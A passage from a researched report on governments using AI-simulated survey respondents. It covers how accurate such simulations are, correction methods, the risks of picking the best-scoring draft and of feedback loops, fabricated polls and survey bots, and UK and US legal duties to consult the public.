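In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared simulations with polls of real people. A simulation is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of 20 people picked at random. The researchers tested sixteen models, from small open ones to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. Thirteen models directly estimated the percentage of people choosing each answer. For the three smallest open models, they instead had each model answer as an individual respondent and used the probabilities it assigned to each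 option.

The models were as informative as polls of 6 to 23 people. A poll of 23 people on a question that splits 60 to 40 typically misses by about 10 points, which is consistent with the errors that Pew and Verasight found. On 250 questions from polls taken after all the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 people. Bang and colleagues say the scores rose because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

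A simulation can be combined with a small survey by counting it as a number of extra respondents. If 51% of 50 real people are in favour, and a simulation that counts as 23 people gives 60%, the combined estimate is (50 × 51 + 23 × 60) ÷ 73 = 53.8%. Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method leaves some of the simulation's error in the result. It also assumes that the simulation is about as accurate on this question as it was on earlier ones. The benefit shrinks as the survey grows, because 23 extra respondents more than double a survey of 20 people but add less than 5% to a survey of 500.

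Giving simulated people too much weight can make a poll less accurate. In 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real people, according to *AI polls are fake polls*. If each agent counted as one respondent and the model behind them was as informative as 23 real people, the formula from Bang and colleagues implies that the mixture was about as accurate as a sample of 250 real people, and so less accurate than the 373 alone.

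Adding more models hardly helped. Together, the sixteen models were worth 25 respondents, because they tended to be wrong in the same way. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been worth 207. Real answers to other questions from the same survey helped much more. The next figures are for Claude Fable 5.2 on 246 questions from weekly American polls.

| What the estimate uses | Worth in respondents |
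|---|---|
| The model alone | 31 |
| The model and twelve others | 33 |
| The model, shown real results for three other questions | 39 |
| The model, shown real results for half the survey | 51 |

The largest gain was for subgroups. With no real data, Claude Fable 5.2 estimated a group's answers as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members would. When the prompt included the survey's overall result, the model was as accurate as a survey of 163 members. Using that overall result as the estimate for every group, without the model, was as accurate as surveying 15.

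Much of this gain comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates support at 60% overall and 72% among renters, and a real survey finds 52% overall. Adding the model's 12-point difference to the real total gives 64% for renters. Any error that affects both simulated figures equally cancels out. This adjustment alone raised the model's worth from 27 to 116.

All eleven models that Bang and colleagues tested with the total in the prompt beat the survey average, unlike the models in Ratto's study, which had to guess the total. So a government that already has a good national poll may be able to use a strong model to break it down by group. But the evidence comes from one American pollster around an election, when party explains a great deal, and may not apply to questions where party matters less, such as bus routes.

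Bang and colleagues compared two designs that a government could use for a new survey, each with 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and adding the simulation was as informative as interviewing 81 people without it, while asking 100 people half the questions each and simulating the other half was as informative as interviewing 72. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies the related problem of how to divide interviews among questions before anyone has answered them.

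### Correcting answers to a question nobody has asked

Sometimes a ministry has old survey data but can't yet survey people about a new policy. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the old answers to correct digital twins' answers to the new question. The method assumes that twins can capture which opinions go together even when they get a person's opinions wrong.

A simplified example uses real answers to an old question on fuel duty to correct simulated answers to a new one on a road charge. Among the twins, 70% favour fuel duty. Of those, 80% support the charge, compared with 30% of the other twins. Simulated support for the charge is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65%. But the old survey shows that only 40% of the real people favour fuel duty. Applying the twins' rates of support for the charge to the real people gives a corrected estimate of 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%.

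The actual method uses many old questions at once. Fan and colleagues tested it on film ratings by 500 people, with GPT-4.1-mini playing the twins. The correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.35 without correction and 0.52 with the best version of the correction. Putting the same real ratings into the twins' prompts raised the correlation only to 0.41. Across thirteen ways of building twins from the Twin-2K-500 data, the improvement ranged from 11% to 417%. The highest percentages may reflect how poor some twins were before correction more than how good they became. On film ratings and an opinion survey, a version that needs only survey totals reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers by 46% to 57%.

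Bang and colleagues found the opposite for national totals. Showing Claude Fable 5.2 the real answers worked better than correcting its output afterwards. A stronger model may make better use of the answers in its prompt, but the models in the two studies were also predicting different things.

The weak point of SYN-DIGITS is its assumption about which opinions go together. Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on party, which makes simulated opinions more closely linked than real ones. If only 10% of real opponents of fuel duty supported the road charge, instead of 30%, true support would be 38%, not 50%, and the old data would not reveal the error.

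Fine-tuning trains the model further on real survey answers. Bang and colleagues cite studies in which it made simulations more accurate. But Fan and colleagues point out that it is expensive, ties the model to its training data, and made some of the twins built by Toubia and colleagues worse than ordinary ones. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) treats fine-tuning and correction as steps that researchers can combine. Basic prediction-powered inference requires different respondents for each step, so a ministry with 500 interviews would have to divide them between the two.

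### Scoring the whole spread of answers

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Global Dialogues, large surveys and deliberations in which thousands of people around the world discuss the future of AI. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes how the organization uses the results to test whether a model can represent a group of people.

The model receives a profile of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and that group's real answers to some earlier questions, such as what share of them find an emotional bond with a pet acceptable. It then predicts how the group answered a question it hasn't seen, such as whether an emotional bond with a chatbot is acceptable, by giving a percentage for every possible answer. CIP compares these with the real percentages.

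Scoring a model on how close its predicted percentages are to the real ones penalises it for exaggerating agreement. If a group splits 55% to 45%, a model that predicts 100% to 0% gets the majority right but puts 45% of people on the wrong side. A model that predicts 48% to 52% gets the majority wrong but puts only 7% on the wrong side. The second prediction is more useful to an official who wants to know how much opposition to expect.

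CIP also tests whether predictions improve when the model gets more information about a group, and whether they are equally good for all groups. It plans a public leaderboard, but its introduction to the framework gives no scores. A high score would be evidence for a simulation that also has the group's real answers to related questions, but little evidence for one that starts from age and region alone. CIP's pilot is about attitudes to AI, so a government would need to run the same test on its own subject, which the design allows.

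### Matching the tool to the decision

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on its use as well as its error figures. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, based on what the focus group is for, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real voters. Much of this reasoning also applies to ministries.

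Whether a simulation is suitable depends first on its purpose. Novelli and colleagues say a party must always use real people if it wants to learn how people make sense of an issue by talking to each other. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority views. The Shin-Kori simulations, in which discussion barely affected the outcome, support this rule.

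If the party only wants to compare several versions of a message, the choice depends on the other two considerations. A general chatbot with an invented persona may be acceptable for an internal brainstorm, but as the stakes rise, the simulation needs firmer grounding in real data. At the highest stakes, such as deciding whether to enter an alliance (the example Novelli gave Karpas), it can suggest what to test, but the party shouldn't act without checking with real people. GovTech has a similar rule for Echo, which produces hypotheses for focus groups to test.

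Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", or running simulations until one gives the desired answer. Party factions already use real focus groups selectively, and simulations make this cheaper. They therefore think it matters who commissions a simulation, who can see the raw output and who decides between conflicting results. A minister's office seeking support for a decision it has already made would face the same temptation.

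### What pollsters require

In June 2026 the members of AAPOR amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). The code now defines respondents as human beings and asks researchers not to use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. Anyone who includes simulated people in a study of public opinion must identify them as simulated.

The accompanying list, AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), requires researchers to explain how they generated the AI responses, state how many responses came from humans, and tell readers plainly if a sample mixes the two. They must also report at which steps a person validated the AI's output. Under the code, these duties apply when researchers give results to a client as well as when they publish them. A ministry that commissions a private simulation from a firm following the code should therefore receive this information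 without asking.

These rules make simulations easier to judge, but they don't set a standard of accuracy. A researcher who has no information about validation can comply by saying so. The code binds AAPOR's members, and a technology company selling simulated publics may not employ any. Most AAPOR members make their living surveying people, so they have an interest in reserving the word "poll" for their own work, but readers do need to know whether anyone was asked.

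Rothschild and colleagues call synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They consider them most useful for testing a questionnaire before real people answer it, for example to find a question that sends respondents to the wrong page, and most dangerous when the sample includes no humans.

Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. FiftyPlusOne, a site that combines polls into averages, announces in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* that it will leave out any poll that includes AI-generated respondents. This protects the averages and keeps them useful for testing simulations, because a model tested against an average that already contained simulated answers would look more accurate than it was.

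### What an official could ask for

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that every synthetic research study document how it built its personas, how strong a claim it is making and which subgroups the claim covers. An official could require this documentation before buying a simulation and ask for evidence on a few points.

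The test questions should be newer than the model's training cutoff, so that the model can't have seen the answers in training. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 real respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, whose results are widely available online, but only as informative as 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes they used.

The vendor should report the average error, and also the error for each question and for each group the policy affects. Even for the best model, half of the total squared error came from a tenth of the questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* adds that a simulation meant to replace individuals should also reproduce how much people differ within a group, how their answers to different questions relate, and how often they skip a question or contradict themselves.

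The official should see results from several models and several prompt wordings. If the results disagree, the simulation is too fragile to use, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. In Bang and colleagues' study, when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Rothschild and colleagues also advise against relying only on language models to check other language models.

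Comparing a simulation with a simple baseline shows whether it adds anything. Bang and colleagues found that giving every answer option an equal share was worth 4 respondents. Using another country's real answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the five open models. An earlier poll with the same question, typically 12 days old, was worth 286. An official who has a recent poll on the subject should start with that poll.

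The vendor should hand over its forecast before real answers exist, along with a log of every run. The log matters as much as the forecast, because a vendor that ran forty versions could later show only the one that turned out to be right and truthfully say it was recorded in advance.

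## What feedback effects arise when policy is tuned to simulated opinion?

Errors in simulated opinion can grow when a ministry does more than consult the simulation once. If it keeps rewriting a policy until the policy scores well, the errors can get into the policy itself. Publishing the simulated figure can carry them into public opinion, and replacing surveys with cheaper simulations can carry them into the data that anyone would need to notice them. Economists and statisticians worked out much of the theory decades before language models existed, but the evidence is patchier. Researchers have measured fake answers in online surveys and the effect of published polls on opinion, but there seems to be no public account of a government going through any of these feedback loops from beginning to end.

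### Picking the draft with the best score

Suppose an office writes 20 drafts of a policy, and exactly 50% of the public would support each one. It scores them on a simulated public whose errors are independent from draft to draft and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points, then keeps the draft with the highest score. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft appears to have, on average, 50 + 1.87 × 7 = 63% support, although its actual support is 50%.

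An office that picks the draft with the highest simulated support tends to pick one whose support was overestimated. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that the option with the best estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. Contractors face a similar problem, because the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

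Real polls have the same problem, but it is smaller because their errors are smaller. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 points, so if 20 drafts each had true support of 50%, the one that polled best would appear to have about 53%. The next table shows the results for other numbers of drafts, all with true support of 50%.

| Drafts tested | Winner's apparent support, simulation | Winner's apparent support, polls of 1,000 |
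|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 51% |
| 5 | 58% | 52% |
| 20 | 63% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 54% |

Few offices could pay for 100 polls, but 100 simulations cost little, so offices are tempted to test more drafts. Verasight found that simulating ten times as many people made almost no difference to the error.

A standard deviation of 7 points, if anything, understates the simulation's error, because it implies an average miss of 5.6 points and THESEUS missed by 6.6. But 20 drafts of one policy probably share part of their error. If the simulation overstates support for every version of a road charge by 5 points, the same draft still wins. If half the variance of the error is shared, the part of the winner's score that comes from luck falls from 13 points to 9.

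Real drafts also differ in true support, which makes the scores more useful. If true support varied between drafts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 20 simulated drafts would score about 66% and really have about 55%. That is better than the 50% expected from a draft picked at random, but an office that believed the score would overestimate support by about 11 points. Polls of 1,000 people would have picked a draft with about 59% support and reported 60%. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) fixed an error in the original paper's figures but kept the conclusion that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

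The paper's remedy is to pull each score towards the average, much as multilevel regression does with small groups. The share of a draft's lead to keep is the variance of true support divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Here that is 25 ÷ (25 + 49), or about a third, which cuts the winner's 16-point lead to about 5. The office can only do this if it knows roughly how large the simulation's errors are and how much true support varies between its drafts. A simpler check is to poll a fresh sample of real people on the winning draft alone, since running the same simulation again would repeat the same error.

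Neither step improves the draft. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) argues more generally that statistical corrections give a more realistic estimate of a choice's value but don't help find a better choice.

The problem gets worse if software writes the drafts as well as scoring them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves with a simple example that the apparent gain from optimizing against a model can be arbitrarily large and entirely spurious. The optimizer can choose an option from the region where the model overestimates most. A program that generated thousands of wordings and kept the highest-scoring ones would probably end up with phrases that a language model rates highly for reasons that don't affect people.

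The evidence for this loop in government is therefore limited to the mathematics and the measured size of simulation errors. The loop could arise if officials adopted the PSC's proposal to have AI representatives score policy options. But no office seems to have published the winning option's simulated score alongside the support it later received.

### Publishing a simulated figure

A published figure can change the opinion it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon considered the same problem in election forecasts, where voters may join the leading side (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the trailing side (the underdog effect).

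Simon showed that a correct public forecast can exist anyway, as long as a slight change in the forecast doesn't make the result jump. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached the same conclusion about prices that year. The reason can be seen on a square graph with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the result it leads to up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point comes true.

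A publisher who doesn't know how people respond, or whose model is biased, will miss that point. Suppose half the public supports a road charge, and an operator regularly publishes updated estimates from a simulation that always overstates current support by 8 points. Publication raises support above the original 50% by a quarter of the gap between 50% and the published figure.

- The first release says 58%, and support rises to 52%.
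- The second says 60%, and support rises to 52.5%.
- The third says 60.5%, and support rises to 52.6%.

The published figure settles at 60.7% and real support at 52.7%. The total shift in real support is the bias times k ÷ (1 − k), where k is the share that passes into opinion, so it is 8 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 2.7 points. A real poll by a newspaper would then find a majority in favour. The publisher could say that the simulation had predicted the winning side, although it had helped to create the majority.

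Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues turned this idea into a branch of machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. They studied a company that keeps retraining a model on data that the model's own earlier predictions have influenced. They proved that under certain conditions the model settles on a stable version. After each round, its distance from that version is at most this fraction of what it was before:

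εβ ÷ γ

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is how strongly the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the model's errors grow as it moves away from its best setting. The guarantee holds only if the result is below 1. In the road-charge example, the figures settle quickly because the corresponding fraction is a quarter.

A stable model need not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that come back never contradict the model. A model can reduce its errors either by learning what people think or by steering them towards whatever is easiest to predict.

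*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that forecasters can always find predictions that influence events and still match them, and can do so efficiently, without knowing in advance how people will respond. But such predictions can be as uninformative as possible. For example, if a forecast gives every voter a 50% chance of supporting a measure, campaigners might respond by working on each voter until the chance really is 50%. The forecast would then match the results perfectly without distinguishing supporters from opponents, while a different forecast might have left people with predictable views.

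### How much do published polls move opinion?

The quarter in the road-charge example is an assumption, and an experiment suggests it is on the high side. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they were to vote for three policies in a referendum. They then told each person that polls showed public support at a randomly chosen figure between 20% and 80%, and asked again.

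Moving the figure from 20% to 80% raised people's own support by about 8 points on average, or about 13.5% of the change. At that rate, published support for the road charge would settle at 59.2% and true support at 51.2%. The same 60-point change raised support for free trade agreements by 13.5 points, a rate of 22.5%. The effects on support for cutting troop numbers in Afghanistan and for public financing of elections were smaller and could have been due to chance. People with strong opinions moved least. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that free trade was different because it didn't divide people by party, and many people had no firm view on it and didn't know what others thought. Officials are likely to use simulations for obscure new policies, which have the same features.

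Other evidence points to little or no effect. The LSE EUROPP Blog describes an experiment on attitudes to Syrian refugees and measles vaccination in which people who saw a poll ended up with much the same opinions as those who didn't. The only sign of a bandwagon was on vaccination, where people who changed their idea of what others thought after seeing the poll tended to shift their own views the same way. Rothschild and Malhotra measured opinions immediately after a single exposure, so they couldn't tell whether the effect lasts or builds up with repeated exposure.

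In all of this research, people believed the figures came from real polls. A figure that readers know is simulated might influence them less, so it matters whether simulated figures are labeled.

Politicians can repeat a poll result without checking it. In August 2026 the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, cited a new poll as evidence that her re-election campaign was "gaining momentum". Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* that the poll was fabricated. The firm behind it, Median Strategies, had posted at least three invented polls and called them a social experiment. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University told Karpas she worries that something similar could happen with simulations, in which politicians ask AI what the public thinks and then reflect the answer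 back to the public. She did not report having seen this happen.

A simulation creates feedback even when it is kept private. Grunberg and Modigliani treated private predictions as having no influence on events, but a ministry will act on a prediction it believes. If a simulation predicts that carers will oppose a clause and the ministry removes the clause, the opposition never appears, and nobody can tell whether the simulation was right.

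### The Axios and Aaru episode

The best-documented case of a simulated figure entering public debate as if it were a poll began on 19 March 2026. Heartland Forward, a non-profit policy organisation in Arkansas, was launching a campaign to halve, within five years, the number of American women who die in pregnancy and childbirth. Heartland Forward's press release (2026) announced that Americans were "united on maternal health" and that there was "a clear national mandate". These claims were based on a simulation by Aaru. The release mentions a "simulation-based polling methodology" near the end, but elsewhere calls the simulation a poll and refers to its "respondents".

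Axios published an interview with the campaign's founder, Olivia Walton, on the same day. The story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, and attributed the finding to Aaru without saying what Aaru does. Walton also said that the public would be less receptive to a national effort than to the campaign's state-led plan. Axios later added the words "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note about the change. It didn't say in the correction that no one had been interviewed for the finding, so readers had to know what a simulation firm does to realize this.

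The figure kept circulating. On 31 March another Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), reported that, according to the non-profit, 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue. It didn't mention the simulation. The same story quoted an Arkansas state representative who planned to reintroduce a bill on health coverage after childbirth, though nothing in it suggests the figure influenced him. The blog post *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026) recounts that in early April Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht criticised the episode in *The New York Times*.

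Heartland Forward's summary of results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%. The claim that a majority trusts them therefore depends on two or three points, which is well within the typical simulation error described in earlier sections. The summary also reports that support for three policies was at least two thirds in all 15 areas tested, and concludes that consensus is deeper than expected. Simulated people vary too little, so a simulation would tend to show this consensus whether or not it existed.

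Heartland Forward's release also says that nearly 60% of Americans "report" complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. Simulated people have no pregnancies to report, so the figure is a model's guess about a medical fact. Hospital records or a survey could establish the real number.

According to the summary, Aaru's method, unlike traditional polling, isn't subject to bias. The summary gives no error rate, and the evidence from Pew, Verasight and others contradicts this claim.

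In July, the polling firm KAConsulting surveyed 1,001 real voters for the campaign. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve, and at least 80% supported 13 of the 15 proposals tested. The simulated support of 76% to 79% for the three policies in March was therefore probably not far wrong, although the two studies asked different questions of different populations. The episode shows how simulated figures can reach the public, but nobody measured whether they changed anyone's opinion.

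### Losing the data that could catch the error

Models need recent answers from real people for training and testing. If governments replaced surveys with simulations, those answers would become scarcer. Suppose support for a charge falls by three points a year while a simulation keeps reproducing the last real survey. After four years, the simulation would overstate support by 12 points, and officials would have no newer survey to detect the error. The correction methods in the previous section would not help, because they all start from real answers.

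Good surveys are already becoming scarcer, but Dimock attributes this to their rising cost. There is no evidence yet that a government has cancelled a survey because it had a simulation.

Fake answers in the surveys that remain are much better documented. In its November 2024 test with 11,114 opt-in respondents, Pew Research Center asked about things that almost certainly nobody in the sample had done. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had invented. Nine per cent said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% gave at least one such answer.

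Most of these respondents were probably people, or simple programs, rushing through for the reward. Pew classified only 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, though it notes that these had a distinctive style and it may have missed subtler ones. The data are also two years old, and today's AI agents are much more capable. One told to answer like an ordinary person would probably not claim to have been to space. The trap questions that worked fairly well in 2024 may therefore miss the fake respondents that matter most now.

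People have a financial incentive to build bots that take surveys. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which five bot accounts each complete 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece and earn their owner $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, the same fraud would earn about $22, because members take fewer than two surveys a month and can't open extra accounts. Members could still have a chatbot answer for them, but not on a large scale.

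Fake respondents distort the data on some groups more than others. In the 2024 test, the trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents, and they also flagged young adults more often. Pew attributes this to fake respondents claiming to belong to those groups. Researchers who use opt-in answers to check or train a simulation therefore have the worst data on some of the groups that simulations already predict poorly, such as young people.

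FiftyPlusOne has warned of a loop in which simulations learn from polls and polls include simulated answers, until real opinion is lost. Suppose, for example, that true support for a measure stays at 50%, one in five answers to an online survey comes from bots, and the bots' support is always 8 points higher than the last survey found. The survey result rises to 52% and stays there, with the bots at 60%. Anyone who compared the bots' answers with the survey would find an error of 8 points, when the true error is 10, so the contaminated survey makes the simulation look more accurate than it is.

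Researchers have seen parts of this loop but not all of it. One part they have seen is fabricated polls appearing in the answers that AI systems give to voters. Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026, published a series of election polls, and admitted on 20 October that it had fabricated data. Innovating for the Public Good had been monitoring how seven AI platforms answered common questions about 63 close races, and *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that Wedgewood's numbers appeared in answers about 15 of them. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the firm described the stunt as an experiment meant to expose weaknesses in polling.

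Wedgewood's polls also entered averages by *The New York Times*, Decision Desk HQ and FiftyPlusOne. FiftyPlusOne bans polls with AI-generated respondents, but the ban can't keep such polls out because it depends on pollsters admitting that they used AI. FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood by examining the firm's raw data.

Nobody has shown that invented polls have changed the output of a simulated public, but it would take only a few steps. Verasight tried adding recent news to the prompts in its THESEUS test, and a system that gathered its own news could add a false poll to its prompts along with it.

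### Choosing the simulator that gives the wanted answer

Picking the draft that scores best with a simulated public out of 20 can mislead an office that is acting honestly. Someone who wants a particular answer can exploit the same selection effect deliberately, by keeping the draft fixed and changing the simulator until it gives that answer.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, measured how much room there is to do this. He started with 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires, one on whether they believe the world is just and the other on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He then varied the model, its settings and the prompt to simulate them in 252 ways, each of which a researcher could defend.

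Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. In the simulations it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the set-up, so a researcher could have reported that belief in a just world goes with a preference for white people, that it goes with the opposite preference, or that the two are unrelated. The most accurate set-up gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. No type of set-up did well at everything, so there was no obviously correct choice.

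Chance explains part of this, because there were only 85 people. When Cummins split the real people into two halves, the correlations in the halves differed by a median of 0.24, close to the simulations' error of 0.26. But even the least random set-ups, with a temperature of zero, covered the same range from −0.40 to 0.78. He also repeated, in 66 different ways, one of the studies by Argyle and colleagues on how well GPT-3 reproduced the links between people's characteristics and opinions. The match with the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

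The average over all the set-ups in the first study was 0.21, close to the true 0.26, but someone who reported only one run they had picked could have claimed almost anything.

The same applies to a policy. Suppose true support is 46%, and results from different reasonable set-ups are spread around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. Any one set-up has a 16% chance of showing a majority. If the set-ups' errors are independent, someone who tries ten has an 82% chance of finding at least one majority. A lobbyist could present that result and describe its method truthfully without mentioning the other nine. An opponent could do the same and report 42%.

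There seems to be no publicly known case of an official, vendor or lobbyist doing this. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because unused runs leave no trace outside the computer they ran on. When a real poll goes unused, at least the polling firm and the respondents know it took place. Novelli and colleagues' warning about "results shopping" is also a prediction, based on what party factions already do with real focus groups.

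Several models can also err in the same direction without anyone arranging it. FiftyPlusOne cites a February 2026 study that asked language models about the 2024 US election every day and compared the answers with high-quality polls. Every model overestimated how favourably people saw Kamala Harris. A campaign that would benefit from such an error could commission simulations from three vendors and present their agreement as confirmation.

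### Legislators who know someone is simulating them

Real legislators can react to how policymakers use simulations of them. Suppose a government needs more votes for a bill and offers local funding to members whose simulations are undecided, but not to reliable supporters. Once members work this out, they have a reason to sound doubtful in speeches and press releases, which companies such as Nostrada.ai use to build clones of them. The simulations would then show more doubtful members, the government would make more offers, and members' public statements would predict their votes less well.

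In this example, being simulated affects both how members vote and the statements used to predict their votes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's framework allows for both kinds of change. Perdomo's proof that accurate predictions are always possible assumes that predictions change only the outcome, so it doesn't cover members who alter their public record to influence a forecast.

This loop is theoretical so far. British members of Parliament know that Parlex exists, because a minister described it in a written answer, but nobody has reported that any of them speak differently because of it. Members already cast protest votes to send a message, so some would probably be willing to use speeches the same way.

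## What is lost when a government simulates people instead of asking them?

A consultation, in which a government asks affected people for their views before it decides, does more than measure opinion. The errors described so far may shrink as models improve and researchers collect more real answers, but even a perfect simulation would not do everything a consultation does, as a case from London shows.

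In 2013 the British government abolished a national benefit that paid poorer households' council tax (a local property tax). Each council had to write its own replacement scheme, with about 10% less money. Haringey, a London borough, proposed cutting support for every working-age claimant by about a fifth. It delivered forms by hand to the 36,000 households that received the benefit and got 1,287 replies. Of the people who filled in the questionnaire, 43% agreed with spreading the cut equally and 44% disagreed. These figures come from *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court's judgment in a case that began when two single mothers challenged the council.

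If Haringey had instead run a simulation that correctly predicted every one of those replies, the council would have had the same information within hours. But the households would not have learned that the council planned to cut their support, and none of them could have objected before it decided.

### What consultation does besides inform

*R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*, a case note by the legal charity LAG, sets out the three purposes Lord Wilson gave for consultation in the main judgment. Consultation leads to better decisions, spares people a sense of injustice, and reflects the democratic principle. A simulation can help with the first purpose.

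Whether asking people helps more than simulating them depends on what officials are missing. Haringey's forms didn't mention that the council could instead raise council tax, cut other services or spend some of its £76.8 million of reserves, and only about 20 of the replies did. A current chatbot would list those options, so it might do better than most of the public here. It is much less likely to produce facts that nobody has written down, such as how a particular family already manages its bills. A simulation could match the 43–44 split without containing any such facts.

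Asking people for their views can also change their minds, because they have to think about the problem. The Korean citizens who discussed the reactors in the Shin-Kori deliberation learned both sides' arguments. Even a perfect forecast of their conclusions by a model would have left citizens no better informed.

A real objector can demand an answer, but an official who dislikes a simulated objection can delete it without explaining why. When the Reverend Paul Nicolson, an anti-poverty campaigner, wrote to Haringey council that the poorest households couldn't afford to pay about £300 a year, the council replied within eight days, asking which group he wanted it to protect and how it should make up the shortfall.

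Finally, people may accept a decision they dislike more readily if they had a say in it. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which students received work targets. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the process fairer than students who couldn't give one at all. Students who could speak only after the decision was final also thought it fairer, but to a lesser extent. So people value a say even when it can't affect the result. An empty consultation could therefore win a government some acceptance, so it matters that the law requires more than asking.

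### The duty to consult

Public bodies in Britain have no general legal duty to consult. *Policy Squared?* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) lists four situations in which a duty arises: an Act of Parliament requires consultation, the public body has promised it, the body has an established practice of consulting, or failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. Courts read these narrowly. For example, a promise must be clear and unqualified, and it creates a duty only if breaking it would be an abuse of power.

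A public body that does consult has to follow four rules, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case:

1. It must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow enough time.
4. It must take the replies into account conscientiously when it decides.

The Supreme Court first endorsed these principles in the Haringey case, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014). The judges ruled unanimously that the consultation was unlawful because the council had presented the cut as inevitable and never explained why it had rejected the alternatives. They didn't order a new consultation because they thought it would be disproportionate. In the UK Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Reed reasoned that Parliament had created this duty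 so that the public could take part in the decision, and that people needed an outline of the realistic alternatives to do so.

The law protects people much less at an earlier stage, when officials are still gathering ideas. In 2021 the government published a disability strategy after a survey that drew 14,000 responses. The survey had 113 questions and four comment boxes, and ministers conceded that nobody could use it to comment on a specific proposal. The first judge decided that the survey was a consultation and had to meet the Gunning principles, but the government won on appeal (*Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others*, 2023). Lewis (2023), in *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations*, explains that the principles apply only when a public body puts forward specific proposals. Randhawa (2025), in *Public law update*, sees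 a wider trend of courts applying them in fewer circumstances. So a department that simulated an early listening exercise instead of holding one would probably break no consultation duty.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a US federal agency to ask for public comment before it makes a binding rule. The agency must publish the proposal, let interested persons submit written data, views or arguments, consider them, and explain the final rule. There are exceptions, such as policy statements and emergencies. Courts also require agencies to respond to significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the US Supreme Court put an air pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern raised in comments about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out.

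### Could simulated replies count?

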